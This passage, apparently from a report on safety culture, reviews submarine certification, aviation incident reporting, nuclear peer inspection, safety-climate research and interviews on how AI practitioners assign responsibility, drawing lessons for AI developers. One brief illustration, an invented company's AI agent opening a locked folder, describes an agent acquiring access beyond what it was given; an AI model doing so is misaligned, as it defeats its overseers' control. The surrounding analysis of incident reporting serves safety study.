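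NAVSEA counts 16 submarines lost outside combat from the First World War to 1963, and one since. The later loss, USS *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 for unknown reasons and did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because losses had already become rarer. In the 18 years after the Second World War, the Navy lost three submarines, *Cochino*, *Stickleback* and *Thresher*, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026. Better navigation and newer designs probably explain part of the difference. *Stickleback*, for example, sank after a collision, which SUBSAFE does not address.

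The narrow scope also means that other kinds of accidents can still happen. In February 2001 USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship and killed nine people. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, reports that two crew members did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. The article describes a culture that went from high to low reliability within hours.

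### Confessing to someone who cannot punish you

The aviation industry's reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early towards Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

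The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976, NASA, which had no power over them, began running the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. An analyst may telephone with questions. NASA then removes identifying details from the account and returns the strip to the sender as a dated receipt. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. It also adds anonymous accounts to a public database.

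The receipt gives limited protection. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still put the violation on the person's record. But it will waive a fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days and had committed no violation in the previous five years, provided the violation was inadvertent and does not reveal that they were unqualified. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

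The Aviation Safety Reporting System puts just culture into practice. The psychologist James Reason, who developed the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), argued that people lose faith in a system that excuses recklessness. One of his tests is whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. David Marx later adapted the approach for hospitals. He proposed consoling people who make honest slips, coaching those who have drifted into risky habits and disciplining those who knowingly take unjustifiable risks, regardless of how much harm results.

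Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, has objected that there is no clear boundary between error and recklessness for managers to find. Someone has to draw the line, often after learning how badly things turned out, so it matters who does. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reduces this problem by setting in advance the main conditions for waiving a penalty. As with hospital error reports, the number of ASRS reports does not show how common a mistake is, and some people report mainly for the waiver. But a single report can reveal a dangerous chart or a confusing instruction.

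### Why nuclear plants let rivals inspect them

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other companies, to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches operators at work, interviews employees, examines maintenance and rates the plant. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential, which makes plant staff more willing to reveal weaknesses but prevents the public from checking the inspectors' work.

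In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why nuclear companies submitted to oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO also presented its ratings to chief executives in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer tied premiums to those ratings. Many of the companies had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers, so they had less reason than most businesses to keep safety knowledge from one another.

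INPO still needed the support of a regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company's management, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Inspections did not always find the danger either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the reactor vessel's lid, even though INPO and the regulator had both visited the plant for years.

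US reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed to the decline, but so did new regulations and the high cost of every idle day. Kroll and colleagues count nuclear power among several industries that changed once companies recognised their survival depended on safety. They also warn that self-regulation without enforcement can lead to superficial compliance.

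### Luck in the nuclear arsenal

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against the safety record of US nuclear weapons, which appeared perfect because the country had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental nuclear war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched military archives for problems that the record did not show.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

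In another case, in January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was there as a backup, watching the early-warning radar so that a broken link would not be mistaken for a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base, or a bomb had exploded, the accident could have caused the false warning the mission was meant to prevent. Sagan also found that military commands sometimes hid or explained away their mistakes to protect themselves, and so learned little from them. Strong discipline and loyalty, which high-reliability researchers had seen as strengths, could make this worse.

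La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had described conditions that seemed to support reliable performance, and had never claimed that any organisation could make accidents impossible. Defenders can also point out that people or safeguards stopped each of Sagan's incidents in time, though it is hard to tell from the outcome whether that was skill or luck. The absence of an accidental war is weak evidence that the risk was low, so near misses matter more. The 42 years without one between the first Soviet atomic test and the end of the Soviet Union are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of accidental war of up to 7% a year.

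### When reliable parts make an unsafe whole

Leveson, Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll raised a different objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They distinguished reliability, which means doing what the specification requires, from safety, which means avoiding unacceptable losses. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. The sensors and the software had both behaved as specified. Staff can also cause an accident by reliably following a procedure that does not fit the situation.

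*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic of that kind, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Making the same design more reliable would not have removed the hazard.

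Part of this dispute is about the word "reliability", which the Berkeley group used for an organisation's ability to keep avoiding disaster. One of Rochlin's defining criteria, which Roberts lists, is that such an organisation cannot easily trade safety for output. But Leveson and colleagues also argued that the group had studied operations whose technology people already understood well. Staff knew what normal operation looked like, so they could recognise departures from it.

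Aircraft carriers became reliable partly because their crews learned at sea while the technology was changing. After 1946 the Navy introduced jets, angled decks and radar-guided landings, and Rochlin and colleagues note that crews had no books on how to combine them. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954 alone. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet navy to lose lives too while learning to operate its first large carrier. An organisation can learn this way only if both it and everyone else survive its early accidents.

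### What could AI developers copy?

An early proposal for AI, in Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), was that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organisation, with the AI watching for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour and the team's. Dietterich also opposed using AI where the organisation around it could not become reliable enough. For example, police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 events, where it produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm might handle that safely, but an officer wearing the same system on a body camera during a gunfight could not.

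Dietterich went further and suggested that AI should monitor a team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt the team's work. That would help only if the AI were more trustworthy than the team. His proposals concern organisations that use AI more than those that develop it. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies high-reliability principles to managing AI agents themselves.

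Recent papers propose bringing these habits into AI development. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns preoccupation with failure into rules for research, supported by public audits and exercises in which outsiders try to break a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge whether a developer actively looks for hidden faults, as well as whether it has safety policies. So far, the argument that these habits will work in AI development rests mostly on analogy and on experience with other software. Kroll and colleagues report that Google's reliability engineers asked coworkers who had worked in safety-critical industries what those industries had in common with reliability engineering. The answers included rehearsing disasters and studying failures afterwards. But online services can tolerate some downtime, which is why an error budget works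 for them.

AI safety researchers have debated whether these operations' methods would work in AI development. In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who helps run an online forum where many of them write, argued that a company planning to develop dangerous AI in stages needs everyone with power, including its engineers, to be ready to stop, and that this had to be among its top three priorities. He cited a group of hospitals that reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of effort, which was longer than some researchers expected to have before AI matched human abilities. Arnold was not sure how far to trust the hospitals' figures.

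One critic replied that checklists suit well-understood work, which most AI research is not. Copying expensive, ill-fitting practices, the critic argued, would produce empty rituals that staff would learn to ignore. The same critic accepted that open reporting and just culture were probably worth copying. The practices differ in how much knowledge of the technology they require. Another critic thought chip designers and makers of self-driving cars were better models, because they build something new each time and employ large teams to find serious faults before release. A third doubted that such safety cultures arise without regulation.

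| Practice | Does it need a settled technology? | Use for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by test records, as in SUBSAFE | Yes, because engineers must know which tests predict failure | It can count missing evidence against a release, but has no test of a model's behaviour as trustworthy as a test of a weld |
| Listening for departures from routine | Mostly, because staff must know what normal looks like | Easier for computer security than for a new model's behaviour |
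| Deference to expertise | Partly, because someone must understand the problem | Useful in an emergency, but nobody may fully understand the model |
| Peer inspection, as at INPO | Partly, because inspectors need shared standards | Direct competitors have more reason to withhold information |
| Authority for anyone to halt work | No | Most useful where a pause is cheap and leaves the system in a safe state |
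| Protected incident reporting | No | A tester can describe an odd result before anyone can explain it |

Incident reporting looks like the easiest practice to adopt early. The tester at Linden, the invented company from the first section, would not have needed to prove that the agent was dangerous before reporting how it opened the locked folder. If a neutral body had received similar reports from several developers, it might have noticed a pattern in incidents that each company had dismissed as a glitch.

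A direct copy of the ASRS would still not protect AI testers enough, because its waiver protects pilots from a government regulator, and a tester is more likely to fear her own manager or a colleague who wants to release on schedule. She would need protection from her employer even if her report were anonymous, because colleagues on a small team might guess who wrote it. The company may also fear lawsuits or embarrassment if a report becomes public. The receiving body would therefore have to remove details that identify the company while keeping enough for other developers to recognise the same fault in their own systems.

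## Does a stronger safety culture measurably reduce accidents?

Case studies of careful organisations cannot show how much their habits contributed to their safety records. To measure this, researchers compare many workplaces, usually by surveying staff and counting injuries. The surveys measure safety climate, meaning the staff's view of how much safety counts. Most of the injuries are ordinary ones such as falls and cuts. Workplaces with a better climate have fewer injuries on average, but there is less evidence that the climate causes the difference, and hardly any about disasters.

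### What the surveys ask

The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first widely used safety climate questionnaire in 1980. He gave its 40 questions to workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies. Workers in the same company tended to give similar answers, and safety inspectors tended to rate the safety programmes more highly at companies with higher scores.

Zohar and Luria (2005) later measured the climate of a whole plant separately from that of each work group, since a careful supervisor may work under careless management. Their questionnaire asks workers how far they agree, for example, that top management considers safety when it sets production schedules, or that their own supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind. The questions concern conflicts between safety and output because, as Zohar and Polachek (2014) argued in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying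 Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, nearly every company officially puts its employees' safety first, so workers learn its real priorities from what happens when safety conflicts with other goals.

There is no standard safety culture questionnaire. Hahn and Murphy (2008) tested a scale with only six questions in health care and nuclear energy, while other scales have dozens. Kines and colleagues (2011) noted that very few of the many questionnaires still measure the same things in a new setting. In 2022, the FAA's aviation safety office used a general survey of workplace norms that did not directly measure attitudes to safety. Only 30% of staff replied, and some could not see how the questions related to their work. The next year, the office switched to questions about specific safety traits. The National Academies committee that reviewed both surveys considered the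 scores the least important part of assessing a culture and thought surveys were mainly useful for starting conversations. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking companies by their scores.

### How strong is the link?

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies on what predicts accidents and injuries at work. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), also a meta-analysis, separates studies that counted injuries after the safety climate survey from those that counted them before it. The two meta-analyses share some studies, so they are not independent.

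Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means a better climate goes with fewer accidents, and zero means the two are unrelated. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in accidents between people or groups that their climate scores could predict.

| What the researchers compared | Sample | Correlation | Variance explained | Source |
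|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's view of the climate, and accidents | 27,639 workers | −0.14 | 2% | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's average view, and accidents | 421 groups | −0.39 | 15% | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's average view, and later injuries | about 450 groups | −0.24 | 6% | Beus and colleagues |
| Injuries, and the group's later average view | 251 groups | −0.29 | 8% | Beus and colleagues |

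The largest of these correlations leaves 85% of the variance in accidents to other factors, including luck and how dangerous the work is. If climate and accidents both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that about 63 in every 100 groups with a better-than-average climate had fewer accidents than average, compared with 37 in every 100 groups with a worse climate. For −0.14, the split would be 54 to 46. These correlations don't show how many accidents a better climate would prevent, because correlation does not establish causation.

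The link between safety climate and accidents is stronger for groups than for individuals, partly because averaging removes personal quirks and partly because injuries are too rare for one person's record to be very informative. Some popular comparisons are therefore unfair because they set group results against individual ones. Christian and colleagues found that group climate had a stronger link with accidents than any personal trait they examined, but they measured those traits in individuals. Among individuals, conscientiousness (−0.26) predicted accidents better than climate did.

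Workers' dislike of their employer probably does not explain the link between safety climate and accidents, though it might lead them both to complain about the climate and to remember more accidents. When Christian and colleagues separated the studies by source of accident data, the group-level correlation was stronger for accidents in official and medical records (−0.42) than for accidents that workers reported themselves (−0.21).

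*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples covering 186,440 people. Across industries, job hazards and a supportive environment most consistently explained differences in burnout, engagement and safety. A supportive environment is broader than safety climate, so this result supports the others only loosely. *How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019) took the link between safety climate and safety as established and combined studies of what produces a good climate.

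### Injuries also change the climate

In many studies of safety climate, researchers surveyed workers and then looked up injuries from the preceding months or years. But workers judge how safe their workplace is partly by the injuries they see. A team that has just seen a colleague break an arm may rate its managers lower, in which case the accident worsened the climate rather than a poor climate causing the accident.

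Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a group's safety climate slightly better than its climate predicted later injuries. The difference was too small to matter, and they concluded that each probably affects the other. Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, argue that a survey can both reflect past accidents and warn of future ones. A good score may therefore partly reflect a group's luck in avoiding accidents over the past year.

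Surveying workers first and counting injuries afterwards removes this problem, but the danger of the job itself may still affect both the survey answers and the injuries. Roofers, for example, have more injuries than office workers every year, however good their managers are, and might also rate their workplace as less safe. Many questionnaires make this worse by asking how dangerous the job is as well as how the company handles danger. Beus and colleagues found that questions about the job's danger inflated the link between past injuries and climate. The studies that counted injuries after the survey used questionnaires with fewer such questions, so this flaw probably did not affect the −0.24 figure much.

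The link also varies between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between safety climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a better climate may not predict fewer injuries. Climate scores also predicted injuries less well over longer periods. The most dependable predictor in the questionnaires was whether workers thought management was committed to safety. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, and the whole estimated range was negative.

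### Changing what supervisors say

An experiment can separate cause from effect if researchers assign the treatment at random. Zohar and Polachek did this with supervisors at one company during a busy period. They asked seven to nine workers under each supervisor what the supervisor had stressed in their most recent conversation. Supervisors in the treatment group received this feedback in two private sessions six weeks apart, and the others received none.

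The sessions encouraged supervisors to talk about safety and production together. A supervisor who discusses output for five minutes and then tells everyone to work safely shows them that output is what matters. Naming the safety rule that applies to that day's rush job gives the impression that safety matters too.

Eight weeks after the 12-week programme, workers in the treatment group reported a better safety climate, better teamwork and a lighter workload. Their units also did better in safety audits, which the researchers measured independently of the workers' answers. None of these measures changed in the comparison group. Self-reported safe behaviour changed in both groups, so the treatment group's improvement on that measure is harder to attribute to the feedback.

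This is the best evidence here that managers' conduct affects safety, and it suggests that a small change in daily talk can have an effect within months. But Zohar and Polachek studied a single company for a short time, and they measured audit results, not injuries. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, give a reason not to assume that injuries fell too. They surveyed factory workers at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. Changes in the workers' opinions did not closely match changes in how safely they behaved, and Cooper and Phillips concluded that the link from safety climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear than people commonly assume.

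### Hospitals copy the aircraft carriers

Hospitals have made the largest attempt to adopt the methods of high-reliability organisations. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething et al., 2012) describes a programme at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that trained staff to prevent errors, reorganised how the hospital managed safety, and investigated the causes of harm more thoroughly. Serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient days, adjusted for outpatient care.

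A fall of two thirds is impressive, but comparing one hospital with its own past cannot show what caused it. Hospitals often start safety programmes after a bad period. If a hospital that averages ten serious events a year starts a programme after a year with 16, the number will probably fall by more than a third even if the programme does nothing. Medicine also improves for other reasons, such as better drugs and equipment.

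Counting serious safety events is also a problem. Such an event is usually one in which care departed from the accepted standard and harmed the patient more than slightly, so people have to decide what the standard was and how far the departure caused the harm. At the hospital group that AI safety researchers discussed in the debate described in the previous section, staff had to report an incident before a risk specialist decided whether to ask for an investigation. Staff who want the programme to succeed may unintentionally apply the definition more strictly each year, which would lower the count.

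Comparison hospitals help with most of these problems. Amirta Benning and colleagues (2011) evaluated the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, a British programme to improve safety across whole hospitals, by comparing nine English hospitals in the programme with nine outside it. Care improved in both groups, and the programme added little or nothing that the researchers could detect. A study of only the nine participating hospitals would have made the programme look like a success. The result makes the successes reported in uncontrolled studies much less convincing, though it does not show that high-reliability methods fail in hospitals, because the initiative used its own mixture of methods.

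### Culture and profit at nuclear plants

Studies of nuclear plants bear more directly on accidents that could kill many people. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from almost 2,900 employees at 63 US nuclear sites, nearly all of the country's, with plant records such as unplanned shutdowns and the regulator's findings. INPO, the industry's own inspection body, had conducted the survey in 2010. Sites with better safety culture scores also did better on several measures in the same year. The evidence that the scores predicted later performance was more tentative.

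With only 63 sites, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.25, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link. Employees also knew how their plant had been doing when they answered, which could have affected their answers, just as injuries affect factory workers' answers. None of the sites had a serious reactor accident in the period, so the study concerns lesser failures that might precede one.

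In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied whether the pursuit of profit makes nuclear plants less safe. After US states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that regulated utilities kept. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and the regulator's enforcement actions. Safety did not get worse after the sales and seems to have improved somewhat, even though the plants produced more electricity.

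This is evidence against the simple claim that commercial pressure erodes safety. A likely reason is that a company paid only for the power it sells loses money during a shutdown, so it has a financial motive to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. For NASA and Thiokol, by contrast, heeding the warning before the *Challenger* launch meant a delay. The profit motive seems to help safety when small failures are expensive for the company, but to harm it when taking precautions is expensive.

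Hausman's finding also depends on conditions that other industries may lack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept inspectors at the plants throughout and could shut the plants down. Most of her measures cover events that quickly cost the owner money. US law limits what a nuclear company must pay after a catastrophe, so the financial motive to prevent one is weaker than the motive to avoid losing a week's output.

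### When good figures mislead

A better climate may also lead people to report more of what goes wrong. Amy Edmondson reached this conclusion by accident in the hospital study mentioned in the first section, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected better teams to make fewer drug errors, but her survey seemed to show that they made more. She then sent a research assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, to observe the units and interview their staff. The assistant's ranking of how openly people discussed mistakes closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

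The result is only suggestive because it covers just eight units, but it affects how to interpret the injury figures. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. If people hide more injuries where the safety climate is bad, those workplaces look safer than they are, and the real link between climate and injuries is stronger than the measured correlations. A company that pays managers for low injury counts may also discourage reporting without reducing injuries.

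Even accurate injury figures can fail to reflect the danger of a disaster, as they did at BP's oil refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Most of the dead were in or near temporary office trailers the company had placed close to the unit.

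BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The Baker Panel reported in 2007 that BP had emphasized and improved personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. But BP had taken its declining injury rate as a sign that it was also managing process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. These two kinds of accident have different causes. Handrails and hard hats don't fix a faulty gauge on a tower, and equipment can be neglected for years without hurting anyone.

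A culture survey gave a better warning. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report (2007), consultants hired by the refinery's managers to study its culture reported in January 2005, two months before the explosion, that workers there had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The consultants collected this evidence before anyone knew the outcome, unlike the evidence in accounts of Chernobyl. It is still one case, which investigators examined because it ended badly.

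### What this says about very large accidents

Nobody can directly measure how much safety culture affects disasters, because disasters are too rare. Suppose that plants with a poor culture have a disaster once in every 1,000 years of operation, and that a good culture halves the rate. With equal numbers of both kinds of plant, a researcher would need about 70 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That would take more than 90,000 plant-years, and the world's nuclear power reactors have run for about 20,000 in total.

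Researchers therefore study smaller failures and assume that whatever prevents them also prevents disasters. This indirect link is weaker than either of the links that form it. If safety climate had a correlation of −0.4 with small failures, and small failures had a correlation of 0.4 with disasters, the correlation between climate and disasters through that route would be −0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance in disasters. The evidence is already weaker for more serious injuries. When Beus and colleagues looked only at studies that counted injuries needing more than first aid, they found two samples, with 50 groups in total. The correlation between earlier safety climate and these injuries was −0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero.

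A weak correlation can still justify a cheap precaution, such as talking to supervisors, when the possible loss is huge. Zohar and Polachek's experiment suggests that these talks work at least for a while. It would be harder to justify relying on a good safety climate instead of safeguards such as keeping a gauge working or moving the trailers.

What AI developers choose to measure matters as much as it did for BP. A falling rate of wrong or offensive answers may be a poor guide to whether an agent will break into a computer system, so a company needs separate measures for the failures that could do the most harm. Surveys could help find neglected dangers if the questions cover those dangers specifically and staff trust the people who read the answers.

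Comparing whole companies' scores would be much less useful. With ten frontier developers, a correlation between safety climate and incidents would have to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, which is stronger than any link with accidents in the studies above. Comparing teams within a company would give larger samples under the same management and reporting rules. A company could also run an experiment like Zohar and Polachek's, giving a random half of its team leaders feedback on how they talk about safety when a release is due.

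## Whom do AI practitioners hold responsible for what their systems do?

Safety climate surveys measure how workers think their employer treats safety. Researchers who study AI developers have more often asked who should prevent the harm a system might do, and who should answer for it afterwards. Most of the practitioners they interviewed accepted that AI can hurt people, but placed much of the responsibility on others, such as clients, lawmakers, colleagues or users. Although this is sometimes an excuse, in other cases those people do have the power to decide.

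Researchers did most of these interviews between about 2019 and 2022, before chatbots and agents became the industry's best-known products. The interviewees worked for many kinds of employer, so the studies cannot show how common these attitudes are at today's frontier developers.

### "It's up to the client"

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. The interviewees' projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they described themselves as go-betweens. They said they built what the law, their organisation and the client required, and that users and the system itself determined what happened after release.

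One interviewee said that legality came first and that ethics was "nice to think about". Another relied on the company's motto to keep its work ethical but could not remember what it stood for. A third advised clients on their options but left the decision to them. A fourth said that clients never raised accountability because they did not understand the algorithms well enough. Decisions were therefore left to clients who understood the systems less well than the practitioners did, and each side could assume that the other was dealing with the ethics.

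The practitioners still accepted some responsibility for their technical choices, and several worried about those choices. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports similarly mixed attitudes. Developers who wanted to prevent harm ultimately left the main responsibility with users, although one working on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing.

### Someone else's module

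Programmers usually build software from modules, self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers on four continents, from companies, universities and open-source projects, to study how this affects responsibility.

Widder and Nafus found engineers at every stage of AI supply chains who placed responsibility at another stage. In such a chain, a university researcher might publish a method, an open-source project might release a trained model based on it, and a contractor might adapt that model to detect intruders on a power plant's cameras. One engineer who worked on general tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes for gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts, did not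 take full responsibility for those parts and expected the client who deployed the service to deal with biased translations. A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality software to defence clients was much closer to the users, but he preferred to leave conversations with them to program managers.

These engineers did not deny that AI could do harm, but they thought preventing it was someone else's job, and their employers often organised the work that way. One engineer said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. Another knew all his clients but expected to lose track of what they were doing once he had 10,000.

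Seeing the people affected could change an engineer's mind. One woman watched training videos of garment workers whose shifts ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the system would record resting workers as doing nothing. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client gave up, rather than openly refusing it. She may have been the only person on the team who had watched the videos.

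Later work supports this account. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find someone able to fix it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise only when technologies from several suppliers interact, so none of the suppliers may know about them. Leveson's point about reliable parts also applies to these risks. The 2026 paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats Widder and Nafus's conclusion, which doesn't count as new evidence for it.

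A frontier developer that trains a model and runs its own chatbot has a much shorter chain and fewer people to pass responsibility to. The chain gets longer again when a customer builds an agent on the model and connects it to their own files.

### Ethics staff who could only ask

Many organisations had people who worked on preventing harm, but those people could rarely stop a product. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and more than half worked alone. Their organisations mostly acted after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators, so some staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out. Participants in a workshop on the findings recommended giving veto power to people at different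 levels of an organisation.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Interviewees said that product teams were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers seldom wanted to delay a launch. Ethics staff had no equivalent of SUBSAFE's independent technical authority and therefore depended on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

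Companies made the problem worse by judging teams on a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users. None of these figures included harm prevention, so it often looked like a cost. The intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful activity alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong. Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden of proof on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

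Adding a measure of harm does not necessarily solve this. When engineers tried fairness tools, they asked the people Ali and colleagues interviewed what score the tools required, and often there was no good answer. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. BP's injury rate at Texas City turned out to be a misleading metric of this kind.

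### Who can act on a concern?

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about ethical concerns they had encountered at work and what came of them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common worry, followed by privacy. The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are among engineers.

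The outcome of a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it challenged. An engineer who noticed a fault in software for simulating construction cranes prompted a big investigation, which traced the fault to a data-entry error. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to the business itself and saw no point in saying so, because the only remedy was to close the company. Lack of savings, insecure immigration status and workplace culture also limited what people could do.

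Practitioners' beliefs and the limits of their roles are separate obstacles to addressing problems, and they need different remedies. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team because problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias. He had the authority to act but saw no reason to, so training might help. Training would do little for the ethics staff, who already saw the problems and needed a veto, or for the engineer at the payday lender, who needed a different job. Widder and colleagues therefore recommend building engineers' collective power as well as helping them spot problems.

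A newer survey suggests that regret and compliance often occur together. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 software developers in 2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. Some may have considered such a feature justified, for instance to improve security, so the share who would act against their conscience may be lower than 74%.

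In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), participants still struggled to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society. One described AI as a collection of methods with no moral component, while another insisted that developers could not blame the data. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions that prevent accountability. In one of them, responsibility is shared among so many roles that nobody has to answer for the result. The pattern has lasted, but these studies do not measure whether it has become more or less common.

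### How people stop feeling responsible

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid the self-criticism that usually stops them from acting against their own standards. He described eight of these mechanisms, and five have close parallels in the interviews by Orr and Davis and by Widder and Nafus.

| Mechanism | What a person does | Possible example |
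|---|---|---|
| Displacing responsibility | Treats an authority as the one who decides | A consultant leaves the ethics to the client |
| Diffusing responsibility | Counts themselves as one of many contributors | An engineer disclaims full responsibility for the parts of his demo |
| Euphemistic labelling | Uses a harmless name | A client calls the monitoring of garment workers "object tracking" |
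| Advantageous comparison | Points to something at least as bad | A researcher says his method enables no abuse that other machine learning does not |
| Disregarding consequences | Keeps away from the harm | A technical lead leaves conversations with military customers to others |

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested diffusion of responsibility in 1975. They told students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which the students didn't know were fake. The students chose stronger shocks when the average of the group's choices determined the punishment than when each student alone was responsible for it. This shows that sharing a decision can itself make people harsher, though giving someone a shock is very different from writing one module of a program.

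Moral disengagement is hard to distinguish from an accurate account of one's limits. The engineer who compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment probably could not stop every misuse of his work. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer's remarks sounded like statements of fact rather than attempts to escape blame. A better test is whether people still pass the problem on once they gain authority. If they do, lack of power was not the main obstacle.

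### What researchers believe about severe risk

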